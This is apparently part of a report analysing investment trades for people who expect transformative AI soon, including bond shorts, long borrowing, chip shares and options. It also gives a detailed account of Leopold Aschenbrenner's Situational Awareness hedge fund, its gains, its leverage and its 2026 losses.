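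### Trades for people who expect AI soon

One of the two trades Chow and colleagues suggested is to bet against long-term government bonds by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back more cheaply after yields rise. They mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about holding such a position in thirty-year bonds. They estimated that a fund of long inflation-linked bonds would lose 60% if real yields rose by three percentage points. They multiplied three by the fund's sensitivity of 20, which is too rough for a change this large. An exact calculation for a single payment due in twenty years, with the yield rising from 1.6% to 4.6%, gives a loss of 44%.

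Betting on a rise in long-term real yields has made money so far. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.97% in August 2026, enough to cut the price of a payment due in twenty years by about 23%. But the S&P 500 nearly doubled over roughly the same period. Inflation also explains more of the rise in yields than AI does, so a trader who made the bet because they expected transformative AI would have profited mostly for other reasons.

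The second trade is to borrow for a long time at a fixed rate and spend the money now. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct in a year, and who can borrow $10 at no real interest, expects to repay only $5 on average. Chow and colleagues suggest that donors could borrow this way to fund AI safety work. Unlike the bet against bonds, this trade doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds, because the borrower has already spent the money. It is costly if AI comes late, since $100 borrowed for thirty years at a real rate of 3% becomes a debt of $243.

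Buying chip shares is simpler, although Chow and colleagues doubt that share prices provide much evidence about AI timelines. The owner gains or loses depending on whether AI spending grows, and can hold the shares as long as necessary.

Long-dated call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, increase both the gain from being right and the loss from being early. Suppose a chip share costs $100. The standard pricing formula values the right to buy it at $150 within two years at about $11, if the share's volatility is 40% a year and the interest rate is 4%. If the share reaches $300 by the time the option expires, the option pays $150, or 13 times its cost, while the share has only tripled. If the share is still below $150 at expiry and reaches $300 six months later, the shareholder has still tripled their money, but the option buyer has nothing. Someone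 who bought a new option every two years for ten years, while the share price stayed at $100, would have spent $57.

| Trade | If investors come to expect transformative AI soon | If AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against long bonds | Gain of about 44% if real yields rise three points | Costs the gap between long and short interest rates each year, and loses if yields fall |
| Borrow long and spend now | The debt matters little to a rich borrower, or nobody repays it | The whole debt falls due |
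| Own chip shares | Large gain if those companies keep the profits | Ordinary return, or a loss after a boom |
| Own long-dated call options | Many times the cost, if the boom comes before they expire | Loses everything paid |

The trades also depend on different outcomes. Chip shares can collapse if AI kills everyone or makes chips plentiful, and bond yields may not rise if only a few people get rich. An investor can therefore be right about when transformative AI will arrive and still pick the wrong trade.

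### Situational Awareness

The best-known investor to bet on fast AI progress is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who commented on drafts of Chow and colleagues' 2023 post. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, and then started a hedge fund of the same name. The fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman (2025) in Fortune.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of the technology were good. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker's account of his essay, which predicted that by 2027 spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defense budget, Chinese spies would target AI companies, software firms would struggle, and AI would outdo people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. The magazine judged that all of this had happened by November 2026.

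Prajan and the Wall Street Journal report these results for the fund. The last column starts with $100 at the end of March 2025.

| Period | Return | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | +67% | $167 |
| July–September 2025 | +33% | $222 |
| October–December 2025 | +56% | $346 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | About $1,870 |
| July–September 2026 | −65% | About $650 |

Someone who invested in Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund at the end of June 2026 had lost 65% three months later. Much of the fund's money probably arrived late. Returns alone would have turned its $1.5 billion in October 2025 into about $13 billion by June 2026, but *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) puts its assets at $45 billion at the July peak. The rest must have been new money, borrowed money or both.

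Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares in suppliers of data centers and bet against software companies. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reports that four of the fund's largest holdings from the spring, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, each fell more than 35% in July 2026, while software shares it had bet against, such as Adobe, rose sharply. Son reports borrowing of up to 400%. If that means the fund's holdings were worth four times its investors' own money, a 25% fall in the holdings would have wiped out that money.

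The fund's banks demanded cash, and it sold its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. The fund lost 67% in July. In *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, the newsletter writer bitfinance writes that the fund had met every demand until then, but that other traders guessed it would soon have to sell. Bitfinance also writes that Aschenbrenner agreed to sell a $3.5 billion stake in Anthropic to save the portfolio, then reversed the deal overnight. In *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, Sosnick (2026) describes a rally in the same shares once investors learned that the forced seller was gone.

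This is very close to the case Shleifer and Vishny described. Nothing in July showed that Aschenbrenner was wrong about how fast AI would improve. The banks' demands made him sell near the bottom, while Citadel could wait for the recovery. Fortune (2026) reports that Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested early in Anthropic and CoreWeave, also lost money on the fund, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission later subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't imply wrongdoing.

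Outsiders would have had trouble copying the fund from its regulatory filings. The filing for the first quarter of 2026 lists $13.68 billion of positions, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). But $8.46 billion of that was put options on nearly every major AI chip company, which gain value when the companies' shares fall. Such filings count options at the value of the shares they cover, and they omit short sales, private companies and most foreign shares, such as the fund's stake in the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. For the same reasons, the 92% fall described in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) is a poor measure of how much the fund cut its investments.

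The fund started trading listed shares again in September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists a stake of more than $440 million in the Australian cloud company SharonAI at the end of that month, along with smaller holdings in IREN and other data-center companies. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% by mid-November, and IREN's fell 41% in October. If the fund kept its whole SharonAI stake, it had lost about $275 million on it by mid-November, but whether it kept the stake isn't publicly known. Hedgeweek also reported double-digit October losses at Chinese hedge funds.

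In a letter to investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner predicted full superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. His 2024 essay had predicted it for 2030. He also reported that the fund had stopped borrowing and betting against shares, and was taking no new money for now. Yet he told investors that the opportunities were the best since the fund began, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *少年AI股神丨對沖基金SA第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. If he is right, the July loss left him with less money to invest in them.

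The fund's returns are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because people write about funds that have made spectacular gains. If 200 managers each borrowed heavily to bet on a different version of the AI boom, and each had an independent 1-in-200 chance of an eighteenfold gain, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them made it. Investors in BOTZ and ARKK also bet on fast progress, in robots and self-driving cars, and did much worse than the market. Aschenbrenner's predictions are better evidence of skill than his returns, because he published them in advance and in enough detail to be proved wrong.

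### Doubt about who would profit

Investors may have understood the technology all along but doubted that particular companies would make money from it. Cassidy (2026), in *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？*, a Chinese translation of a New Yorker column, points out that the optimistic case depends on OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies dominating the market and customers paying high prices for their best models. Competition threatens both, and the leading American laboratories have already lost much of their share of OpenRouter's traffic.

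Doubt that chipmakers would keep the profits from AI fits 2026 better than earlier years. Nvidia's profit margin rose along with its revenue after 2019, so investors who had this doubt then were wrong. They also misjudged which companies would lose from AI, as their later reversal on publishing and information companies showed.

By November 2026, Nvidia's shares cost 15 times its annual profit, probably in part because investors doubted its future profits. Aschenbrenner thinks the AI laboratories' valuations imply only moderate growth, but he expects their annualized revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling about every five months from July 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster than that between late 2025 and July 2026, so his forecast allows for some slowdown.

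He is more pessimistic about chips. Dina reports that he expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors and most of today's companies to lose their value on the way to superintelligence. An investor could therefore have the shortest AI timeline in this report and still decide not to buy Nvidia at 15 times profit.
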